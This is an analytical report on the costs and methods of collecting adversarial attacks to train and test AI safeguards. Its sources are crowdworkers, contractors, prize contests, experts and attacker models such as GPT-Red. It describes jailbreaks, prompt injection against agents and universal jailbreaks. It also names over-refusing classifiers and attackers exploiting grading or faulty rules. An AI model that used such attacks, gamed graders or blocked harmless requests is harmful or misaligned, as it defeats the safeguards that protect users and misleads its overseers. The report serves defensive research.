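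The $4.40 figure relies on workers' judgments of whether their own attempts succeeded. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, they and the original writers often disagreed about which attempts had succeeded. Their agreement on a simple yes or no was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If reviewers had confirmed only half of the reported successes, each confirmed success would have cost $8.80.

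About 50 workers wrote 80% of the attempts, and some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. A few prolific workers reused a template, changing a word or two each time, which added more attempts but taught the model little.

The collection also had gaps. The chatbots could write computer code, but nobody tried to get harmful code from them. Anthropic staff found a type of weakness that no crowdworker had exposed. Some workers asked about weapons or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues doubted that they knew enough chemistry to tell whether the answers were dangerous.

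Anthropic trained its reward model on comparisons from attacks on a version of its largest chatbot that had no training against attacks. In one later version of the chatbot, the reward model scored 16 possible replies and the software showed the least harmful. Anthropic trained another version by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores.

Crowdworkers found the version that chose among 16 replies hardest to attack, though it often stayed harmless by being evasive. Among chatbots trained with reinforcement learning, larger ones resisted attacks better according to the reward model's scores, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The workers' ratings are the more independent measure, because these chatbots had learned to score well with that reward model.

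Ganguli and colleagues also provide rare evidence on distress from a survey of the reviewers, who read harmful conversations that other people had written. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31. The survey drew only 49 responses from 15 people, who could preview and skip conversations and were in daily contact with the researchers. It is weak evidence about people who do this work for months without such support.

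### Redwood's classifier for violent text

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a safety classifier through several rounds of attacks. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the classifier had to block any fourth sentence that introduced an injury. Injuries stood in for the catastrophic failures that a future AI system must never produce. The team chose injuries partly because people can recognise them without expertise.

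The contractors came mainly from Upwork and Surge AI. Surge AI says the best attackers had a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning, and a lot of patience. The company sells the labor of such workers and gives no figures comparing them with anyone else.

Redwood built up the training data in four stages.

| Stage | Training examples | Share that labellers marked as injurious |
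|---|---|---|
| Story excerpts with endings written by a model | 166,210 | 10% |
| Attempts that contractors wrote unaided | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3's paraphrases of successful attempts | 12,514 | 21% |
| Attempts that contractors wrote with a special tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Contractors saw the classifier's score as they typed. The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements, which saved the contractors a lot of trial and error. They could submit a text once its score fell below 5%, if they believed it still described an injury. Labellers often disagreed with them about whether it did, as the table shows.

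After the final stage, Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors needed to find a text that got past the classifier. They didn't know the contractors' hourly pay, because another company handled it, but Redwood put the cost of a success that took 13 minutes at about $8. That implies roughly $37 an hour, the rate used in the table to convert the other times to costs. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

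| | Before training on attacks | After training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14), $8 | 26 minutes (24–29), $16 |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24), $12 | 44 minutes (31–67), $27 |

The tool cut the time per successful attack by about a third at first and by about two fifths after the model was retrained on attacks. Contractors also found the work much less frustrating with the tool. Retraining roughly doubled the time per successful attack, with or without the tool.

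Redwood's training examples probably cost less than the figures above, because a text had to score below 5% during training but below about 0.2% in the final measurement.

Checking the attempts cost little compared with writing them. Two people labelled each attempt in the final test, and a third decided when they disagreed. Redwood's estimates imply that each label cost about 33 cents, so checking added around 70 cents per attempt. Labellers disagreed on about 10% of the attempts but only 0.4% of ordinary texts, so the attempts needed a third labeller about 26 times as often.

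Even at $16, a successful attempt cost far less than finding a failure by labelling ordinary text, which Redwood estimated would cost about $10,000. Only about one in every 30,000 sentences that the original classifier accepted contained an injury.

### What the extra minutes were worth

With $8,000, a developer could buy 1,000 successes against Redwood's first classifier but only 500 against the last. If another round of training doubled the time per success again, the same money would buy 250. Surge AI expected its next round to be significantly harder, because the retrained classifier would probably recognise the strategies Surge had already used.

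The developer also wants each successful attack to take longer, since real attackers face the same difficulty. But doubling the time from 13 minutes adds only a modest obstacle. Training on attacks also didn't measurably improve the classifier on ordinary text. The first and last versions each missed two of 2,447 injuries, and both blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences.

Redwood's researchers later judged that they had fallen well short of their goal of a filter that never seemed to let an injury through. They regretted the positive tone of their first announcement. After the paper came out, one of them spent about 40 minutes with the tool and got an unmistakably gory sentence past the classifier.

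The researchers thought the classifier had been too small to learn much from about 6,000 attacks. Most of the contractors' examples were also borderline, such as a sentence that only hinted at an earlier death, so its training included few blatant injuries that it was likely to miss. The researchers suspected that some of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks and flagging only text with those signs more readily.

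The researchers had also retrained the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. Many contractors found a simple tactic that worked and kept using it. They recommended collecting attacks in small batches and retraining the classifier after each one, so that a tactic soon stops working. Each successful attack would then cost more, but fewer examples would repeat one another.

### Specialists

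Some subjects need attackers who know more than the average crowdworker. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) reviewed six red-teaming projects, including work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Crowds had limited time and mostly stayed with subjects where harmful replies were easy to get. Handpicked experts in fields such as national security, healthcare and law explored their subjects in more detail. They also had fewer limits on their time and sometimes worked with versions of the model without safeguards, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

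The best figures on specialists' time come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, and have found one in every system they tested. But the time they needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Davies, an AISI researcher, gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

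The red-teamers in *Render Before Reading* cost $139 an hour. At that rate, a universal jailbreak would have cost $23 for the earlier model and about $970 for the later one. The increase is far larger than Redwood's, but AISI compared two different products, while Redwood compared versions of one classifier. Developers may have improved their safeguards in many ways besides training on human attacks.

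The time it takes to jailbreak a model can depend heavily on the subject. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. He attributes the improvements in protection to developers' effort and investment, including separate classifiers around the model, rather than to more capable models. A price quoted for attacks on one subject may therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same target model.

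Specialists can also check attempts that other people write. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people held 8,360 adversarial conversations with a Google model. Medical professionals judged the conversations about medicine, and professional fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. Members of a demographic group usually judged the attacks on that group.

The participants spent 1,614 hours attacking and 1,622 hours judging, or nearly 12 minutes of each per conversation. If everyone were paid $20 an hour, each conversation would cost $3.86 to write and $3.88 to judge. If the judges were doctors paid $150 an hour, judging each conversation would cost about $29. Redwood avoided most of the expense of judging by choosing a subject that anyone could judge in seconds.

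### Prize contests

A contest attracts more attackers than most developers could hire, and the organiser pays only those who do well. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held one from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with AISI and sponsors including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Entrants tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated situations, such as managing patients' medical records. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, more than 62,000 of which succeeded.

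*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 models did in a later contest. The contest covered only prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attacks tested in *Render Before Reading*. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply.

| | Contest of March–April 2025 | Later contest on hidden instructions |
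|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |

Entrants in the later contest could test an attack privately before submitting it for a verdict. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and 12.8% succeeded. The seven hired red-teamers in *Render Before Reading* had a similar success rate, 13.3%, but each of their successful attacks cost $52.

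Contests are cheap largely because entrants do so much unpaid work. If each attempt in the 2025 contest took one minute, the entrants worked for 30,000 hours and the prizes came to less than $6 an hour. Prizes can also be very uneven. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes another contest in which the top scorer won $8,000 and the seventh-placed entrant $250. A contest also has to attract skilled people, which a developer can't count on if the work is dull or the subject unpleasant.

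Some models were much harder to attack than others. In the later contest, 8.5% of attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Dividing the prize money equally among all attempts gives about 15 cents each, so a success cost less than $2 against Gemini and about $29 against Claude. As in AISI's tests, a model's capability was a poor predictor of how hard it was to attack. More capable models were slightly harder on average, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance.

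The expensive successful attacks were also the most useful for testing other models. When the organisers tried attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the tested attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The test included only 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, so the percentages are uncertain, but the difference is very large. A developer that buys attacks on an easy target to save money may learn little about a well-defended one.

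Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest. The organisers didn't retrain the models between attempts, so entrants could keep using a method that worked. Dziemian and colleagues traced 63 nearly identical successes to a single entrant, whose method worked on nine models. If the organisers had retrained the models, as Redwood did, the entrant would probably have had to find a new method much sooner, and each success would have cost more.

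Gray Swan has since made the contest a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes, in which people attack agents in the software that customers use. This should give a better idea of real attackers' costs than the earlier contest, where entrants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew the exact action they had to cause.

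### Costs and uses compared

The table collects the estimates, which cover payments to attackers, or to the company that supplied them, but not researchers' time or computing.

| Attackers | Cost per success | Use of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants in the 2025 contest | $2.77 | Testing |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | $4.40 | Partly training a reward model, partly testing |
| Entrants in the later contest | $4.63 | Testing, and shared with developers |
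| Redwood's contractors, using the tool | $8, rising to $16 | Training and testing a safety classifier |
| Seven red-teamers hired through a specialist company | $52 | Testing a defence |
| AISI's experts, at a hypothetical $139 an hour | $23, rising to about $970 | Testing safeguards |

The standard for success varied. An Anthropic crowdworker could count a single rude reply as a success, while an AISI expert had to defeat the safeguards for a range of requests. One universal jailbreak might yield 100 harmful conversations at less than $10 each, but they would all use the same method, so a classifier trained on them might learn to block only that method.

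Only Anthropic and Redwood clearly trained oversight models on the attempts. The organisers of the 2025 contest selected 4,700 attacks to test other models, and planned to keep part of the test private so that developers couldn't train for it. The prize money works out at about $37 per attack in the test. Dziemian and colleagues made a similar test from 2,679 attacks, at about $15 each. They also gave each developer the attacks on its own models for robustness research, but they don't report whether any developer trained on them.

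Once a developer trains on a set of attacks, it can't use the same set to measure how well the model resists new ones. After its final round of training, Redwood had contractors write new attacks on the classifier. Each successful attack costs more at this stage because the classifier has improved. At Redwood's prices, 3,000 successful attacks for training would cost $24,000, or $8 each, and another 500 for testing the retrained classifier would cost $8,000, or $16 each.

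## Attacks and training data written by models

Human-written attacks become more expensive as the target model improves. The cost of model-written attacks depends mainly on how much computing power developers choose to use. The cheapest method is to prompt a model to generate examples from a written policy. Letting a fixed attacker model revise its attempts against the model in training costs more, and training both models at the same time costs the most.

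### Examples written from a policy

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were trained largely on text that models wrote from a policy listing harmful and harmless topics. For chemical weapons, for example, the policy lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and the properties of household chemicals as harmless. A model trained only to be helpful, and therefore unlikely to refuse, wrote the requests and replies, and another model removed any remaining refusals. Anthropic also gave the helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked it to write new attacks, some spanning several turns of conversation.

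A million such examples would cost $15,000 if each were 1,000 tokens long and a million tokens cost $15. More data generally helped, as did more ways of varying it. But Anthropic later trained a much simpler detector, which reads the protected model's internal activity, and found no improvement from using more than about a quarter of the examples.

An improved version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests that included techniques absent from the training data. Running this version added 23.7% to computing costs. But models had helped write both the training data and the tests, so the classifiers might have been less effective against jailbreaks written by people.

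### People as testers

Before making these improvements, Anthropic had paid people to attack a prototype. It invited 405 of 800 applicants to a private contest, and 183 actively took part. They had to find one way to make the protected model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025, 339 people attacked a public demonstration that used eight questions about chemical weapons. The table also includes the final version of the 2026 successor.

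| Test | Estimated hours | Prize money | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contest on a prototype | 4,720 | $95,000 paid | None |
| Public demonstration | 3,700 | $55,000 paid | One |
| Final version of the successor | 1,736 | Up to $35,000 offered for a full success | None |

The payments come to about $20 an hour for the private contest and $15 for the demonstration, far below the median of $90 advertised for red-teaming jobs.

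The private contest's result is less impressive because the prototype blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. The best attackers also gained many of their points by exploiting the grading, for example by getting very long replies that covered enough of the expected details. In the demonstration, the system held out for five of the seven days. Four entrants then got it to answer all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a truly universal method.

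Further attacks exposed a weakness that more training data could not fix, because the old output classifier received only the reply, without the request that prompted it. Its successor receives both, but Anthropic still trained it on synthetic text.

Anthropic compared versions by counting serious successes, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

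| Version | Attackers' queries | Serious successes | Successes per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Classifier that reads request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Testers had too few successes against the three newer versions to rank them. If the final version were only as good as the two-stage one, testers would have found at most one serious success about 48% of the time. They had 8 serious successes in 993,000 queries against the newer versions combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the earlier design. That is moderate evidence of an improvement, though Anthropic also changed the prize rules and half of the questions over the same period.

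A universal jailbreak may exist even if no one finds it in a contest. Experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version with automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Anthropic used people mainly as testers, but it probably also trained on some of their attacks. One test set of about 7,000 human attacks included only those by people whose attempts had never been used as training data, which implies that other people's attempts had.

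### A fixed attacker that revises its attempts

Examples written from a policy aren't tailored to the weaknesses of the model being trained. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI had an attacker model test its drafts on GPT-5-Mini, the model they were training. They wanted to teach GPT-5-Mini to put instructions from the system first, followed by those from the application's developer, the user, and finally any tools it consults, such as a search engine.

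Each instruction narrows the set of acceptable replies, unless it conflicts with a higher one. If Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of replies still acceptable after the higher instructions, and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the next instruction, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any replies satisfy both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, and the user asks for a reply in French that contains the PIN. The model should reply in French and leave out the PIN.

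A language model wrote the tasks. Each had a high-ranking instruction, a blank space for a conflicting message, and a short program to grade the reply. During training, the attacker filled the blank as follows:

1. It drafted a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the high-ranking instruction.
2. It tried the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and saw whether the reply passed the grading program.
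3. It revised the message and tried again, up to a fixed number of times, then submitted a final version.

GPT-5-Mini then answered the final message several times and was trained on the grades by reinforcement learning. The attacker was not trained, but its attacks still became harder because it was revising them against GPT-5-Mini as that model improved.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
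|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe replies when given a safety policy | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Score on an internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Human attempts per task | 33 | 52 |

The human results are the most persuasive, because the 127 attackers could adapt to the model's replies and could win a cash bounty. After the model's training, they made more attempts but had about a third as many successes. They averaged about 91 attempts per success before training and 448 after.

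Some of the training tasks contained harmless requests that the attacker had rewritten to look forbidden, and the model was penalized for refusing them. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out and trained on attacks alone, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

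The fixed attacker also left weaknesses unexplored. After training GPT-5-Mini, the team kept it unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against it. The new attacker rarely succeeded at first, but it succeeded more often as training went on.

### Training attacker and defender together

OpenAI's next step was to train both sides at once. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker model that learned by playing against a varied group of defenders, which were learning too. Most of the work concerned prompt injection. One round went like this:

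1. The software chose a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as stealing simulated private data. It also chose one place where the attacker could insert text, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red drafted an attack, tested it on the defender, revised it and submitted a final version.
3. Programs and model judges checked that the attack obeyed the rules. An invalid attack earned nothing.
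4. The defender carried out its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earned a reward if it achieved its goal, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updated both models.

The team added attacks to tasks that OpenAI already used to train its ordinary models, which gave them a wide range of scenarios. They started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Training it took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model, and they call it the largest documented safety training run.

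In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Human contractors did the same when Redwood retrained its classifier too rarely. Using many defenders, each robust in different ways, pushed the attacker to target each one's particular weaknesses. When the team trained an attacker against nine fixed models and then tried the attacks made for each model on the other eight, many failed. A varied group of opponents may therefore be worth paying for even if the attacker stays the same size.

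A smaller experiment gives some evidence that the extra training was useful. Wallace and colleagues trained a defender against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when trained against the attacker that learned.

Training an attacker is a large fixed cost, so it makes sense only for a developer that needs many attacks. Suppose training costs $10 million and the attacks are free after that. Red-teamers in *Render Before Reading* cost $52 per successful attack, so the developer would need about 192,000 successful attacks to break even. If each success would otherwise cost $970, the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak of a well-defended model, it would need about 10,300. The case for training an attacker gets stronger as targets get harder for people to beat.

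### How GPT-Red compared with people

To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues borrowed scenarios from the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that models wrote against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it couldn't test its drafts and considerably better when it could. GPT-Red did best.

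GPT-Red also worked outside its training scenarios. On ten data-theft tasks, it kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled. It practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then achieved all three of its goals against the real machine, including cancelling another customer's order.

Wallace and colleagues warn that these results don't mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything. People might find new scenarios, or whole classes of attack, that it missed. Its training also included relatively few attacks that used images or several turns of conversation, and few attempts to get forbidden content.

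### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, in which the attack comes from the user. The Hacker News (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 had been OpenAI's leading model four months earlier.

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 could resist attacks other than those it trained on. They sorted some of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also kept some kinds of task out of training, including all tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks on these tests. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attacks on it in the contest scenarios succeeded.

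GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people had written for the contest. This is weaker evidence than the human test of GPT-5-Mini, because the contestants had written their attacks for earlier models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red can adapt its attacks, but it also wrote many of the attacks used to train GPT-5.6.

The results don't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because there was no otherwise identical GPT-5.6 trained without it for comparison. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.5 in other ways, and OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2.

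OpenAI still used human experts and outside organisations to test GPT-5.6, alongside an automated search for universal jailbreaks, according to its safety report. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. At a hypothetical $1.50 an hour, it would have cost just over $1 million, about 11 times what Anthropic paid in its private contest.

### What carries over to separate oversight models

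The two OpenAI projects trained models to resist attacks on themselves, whereas a safety classifier or monitor has to recognise an attack or a bad reply in another model's conversation.

A developer can adapt the training method by putting a classifier in the defender's place. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2025 project, DuoGuard, that did this with a multilingual safety classifier. The developer would have to change the attacker's reward, because an attacker rewarded only for getting text past the classifier could submit harmless or meaningless text. The reward should also require the attack to produce a harmful reply from the protected model. Similarly, Redwood's human attackers had to write sentences that got past the classifier and still described an injury.

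Reusing the finished attacks is cheaper but less reliable. An attack that works on one model may fail on another, so attacks selected for fooling GPT-5.5 may be easy for a classifier to spot. The finished attacks also include only examples of what to block. Guo and colleagues' experience with needless refusals suggests that a classifier would also need difficult harmless examples, which Anthropic's policy-based method supplies from the start.

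Guo and colleagues had the trained version of GPT-5-Mini monitor its own replies for violations, and counted an attack as a failure if the monitor caught it. People then succeeded on 7.1% of tasks instead of 11.7%. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, even before accounting for each person attempting several tasks. People also made fewer attempts per task against the monitored version. The team did not use an untrained GPT-5-Mini as the monitor in this test, so it is unclear whether training on attacks had made the model better at monitoring.

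The main obstacle for critics is grading. An attacker could plant errors for a critic to find, but someone or something must confirm that each error is real. Guo and colleagues used only tasks that a program could grade. They suspected that this might be essential when both sides learn, because otherwise the two models could drift from the intended goal. Wallace and colleagues used model judges for some tasks, with extra filters against cheating. Software tests could check the findings of a critic of code, but a critic of legal arguments would depend on a judge that both models might learn to fool.

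### Why success rates are hard to compare

A headline such as "the machine succeeded twice as often as people" can mean very little. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues explain that an attack success rate usually gives the share of goals an attacker achieved, which depends on how many attempts each goal allowed. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

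chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A published comparison reported success rates of 89% for one automated method and 31% for another, but the first method had 392 replies to choose from for each goal and the second had one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 392 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same formula can be applied to the people who attacked GPT-5-Mini. Their average success rate was 1.5% per attempt, and they made about 33 attempts per task. The formula predicts success on 39% of tasks, close to the actual 36.2%. For an automated attacker with the same success rate per attempt, it predicts success on 99% of tasks with 300 attempts at each. The formula is only a rough guide, because attackers learn from their failures and some tasks are harder than others, but it shows why a developer should ask for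 the number of attempts along with the success rate.

Comparisons between models and human attackers also depend on how skilled the humans are. Guo and colleagues' 127 attackers had education ranging from high school diplomas to doctorates, and their fields varied. Contest entrants choose to take part, and a few may be far better than the rest. A model that beats the average entrant could still do worse than the best one, or than a specialist who spends a week on a single target. "Human" results can also include help from machines, as some entrants in Anthropic's private contest used language models to develop their attacks.

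GPT-Red's comparison with people has some of these problems. Its strength is that it used the same scenarios for both, but people and GPT-Red did not get the same time, budget or number of tests on the defender. GPT-5.5 improved substantially just from being able to test its drafts, so part of GPT-Red's lead may come from the amount of testing it could do. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether people have ideas that the machine lacks, though a developer may not care, because cheap testing is one of a machine's advantages.

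Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a success. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

measured success rate = tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so its labels give success rates of 46% and 60%.

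False successes matter more as models become more robust. Suppose only 1% of attacks really work, and the judge recognises 90% of those but wrongly counts 3% of the failed attacks as successes. The measured success rate will be 3.9%, and if a developer pays for the recorded successes or trains on them, about three quarters will be failed attacks.

The list of goals can also be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had labelled as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They considered only one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would look unsafe in the other study's results, regardless of who wrote the attacks.

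### What people still supply

Models now write most of the text in these designs, but people decide what it is for. At Anthropic, the policy determines which topics a classifier is trained on and where the line falls between chemistry lessons and weapons advice. For IH-Challenge, OpenAI's staff chose the order of authority and the kinds of instruction used in training. GPT-Red's developers decided which parts of a task the attacker could alter and what its goals were. If they leave out a kind of target, the attacker may never be trained on it, however much computing power they use.

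People also have to check that the attacks are valid, because a trained attacker will exploit a badly written rule. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the rules banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program would treat Chinese characters as a violation. A defender trained on many such cases might learn to avoid Chinese. For IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues tested each grading program on sample replies that should pass and others that should fail. These tests removed nearly all the faulty programs they could identify but could not guarantee that the rest were correct, so they also reviewed the tasks by hand.

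Some faults lie outside the models. One entrant in Anthropic's private contest seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic investigated, it found that its software had been showing attackers up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. More training data would not have fixed this, and testing the classifier alone would not have revealed it.

Human attacks are also useful as tests that a developer keeps out of training. Anthropic warns that a developer who relies only on synthetic tests may fit its classifier to a limited set of cases, and recommends regular human red-teaming as well. Old human attacks gradually become less useful as tests. GPT-5.6 now resists every attack in the contest set, so someone has to write harder ones to test whether a later model is any better.

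## How pay rules and instructions change what gets written

A developer that wants harder attacks or subtler planted errors must decide what to pay for and what instructions to give writers. Writers soon learn which texts earn the most for the least work, and an oversight model may learn very little from them.

### Paying for time or quantity

Scale AI's Outlier and similar platforms pay by the hour for drafting test prompts and grading models' output, according to Nieman Lab. Hourly pay suits work in which success is rare or unpredictable, because writers are paid even when an idea fails. But it also pays the same for careless work as for careful work.

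Employers set target times for hourly work. In Fortune (2023), a contractor who worked on Google's chatbot described an automatic system that flagged people for taking too long, though Google disputed this. A strict target turns hourly pay into pay per item. A writer who earns $50 an hour and has two hours for a task gets $100 for it, however good the result. The simplest way to finish on time is to choose a fault that is easier to write into the example.

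Pay per item rewards quantity. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, kept reusing the same template. The timing of payment also matters. American platforms generally pay when a worker submits the work, while Chinese ones often pay only after checking that it meets a standard, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre.

A buyer that pays on submission pays for bad work too. Futurism describes a Scale AI programme that was supposed to supply Google with experts. Internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. show that contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and GPT-written text between March 2023 and April 2024, and that many were still paid. If the buyer pays only on acceptance, writers earn nothing for the time they spend on rejected texts. A writer who submits four texts an hour at $5 each and has 30%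 accepted earns $6 an hour. Those who attempt the hardest material will be rejected most often, so they have the most reason to leave or try something easier.

### Paying for each success

In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the research engineer circe describes a friend, R, who wrote mathematics questions for Outlier. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but R earned nothing for a question if the model solved it quickly. About half of his tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour. If he had split his time equally between writing and reviewing, and a third of his writing hours had gone unpaid, he would have averaged about $29 an hour.

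Paying writers for each success gives them a reason to keep trying after their first ideas fail, but also to repeat whatever works. Suppose each success earns a $10 bonus, and a writer needs 40 minutes to find a weakness but four minutes for each variation on it. Searching for new weaknesses then pays $15 an hour, while repeating an old one pays $150. The developer can pay less for repeats or, as Redwood's researchers recommended, retrain the model after every small batch. Paying less for repeats requires someone to decide whether two attacks use the same weakness, and writers will try to make old attacks look new.

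A question can seem to fool a model only because it has two defensible answers or because the writer's own answer is wrong. Each question in *Humanity's Last Exam* had to stump leading models and was supposed to have an unambiguous answer that was easy to verify. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, later judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers checked for themselves and put the error rate at 18%.

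Keeping only the questions that models fail concentrates such errors, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. If 3% of the roughly 70,000 attempted questions had wrong keys, and the models were marked wrong on all of these, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that the models appeared to fail. Human reviewers were supposed to remove them, but The Decoder reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

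A better check is to give the question to a second expert without the writer's answer, and to pay the bonus only if the two agree. The check has to catch enough bad items to make honest work pay better. Suppose a genuine success takes 20 minutes to write and passes review 90% of the time, while an ambiguous item takes five minutes and passes 40% of the time. With a $10 bonus, a writer would earn $27 an hour from genuine successes and $48 from ambiguous items. Reviewers would have to catch more than 77.5% of the ambiguous items for genuine work to pay more. Deducting $4 for each rejected item would also make genuine work pay more, at about $26 an hour against $19, but it might discourage writers from trying difficult ideas.

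When a program does the checking, the developer has to design tasks that attackers can't distort. For IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues avoided tasks that an attacker could make too hard for the model, for example by asking it to count thousands of words instead of a few. Miscounting is not disobedience, so a successful attack of this kind would teach the model nothing about obedience. They also let attackers write only the lower-ranking message, so that the program could grade every reply against the higher-ranking instruction alone.

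### Sharing a bounty

Guo and colleagues used a different rule for the 127 workers who attacked GPT-5-Mini. Each worker received base pay and was assigned ten combinations of a system and a type of task to attack. There were 19 types of task and three systems: the model before training, the model after training, and the trained model with a monitor. OpenAI set the bounty for each combination at $30 per person assigned to it, and divided the bounty among those who succeeded. Most combinations had 17 people, for a bounty of $510.

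With equal shares, a lone winner receives $510, two winners receive $255 each, and 17 winners receive $30 each. If n people are assigned and each has the same independent chance p of success, a winner's average share is

$30 × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) ÷ p.

The table applies this formula to the success rates in the experiment, with n = 17. The last column shows each person's expected earnings from a flat bonus of $83 per success, which would pay the same as the formula on the untrained model.

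| System under attack | Success rate | Average share for a winner | Average bounty per person assigned | With a flat $83 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.2% | $83 | $30 | $30 |
| After training | 11.7% | $225 | $26 | $10 |
| After training, with a monitor | 7.1% | $302 | $21 | $6 |

With a flat bonus, people would have had much less reason to work on the trained model. The shared bounty made the hard systems almost as rewarding as the easy one, which was one of the team's aims. The actual shares will have differed from these averages because some types of task were harder than others.

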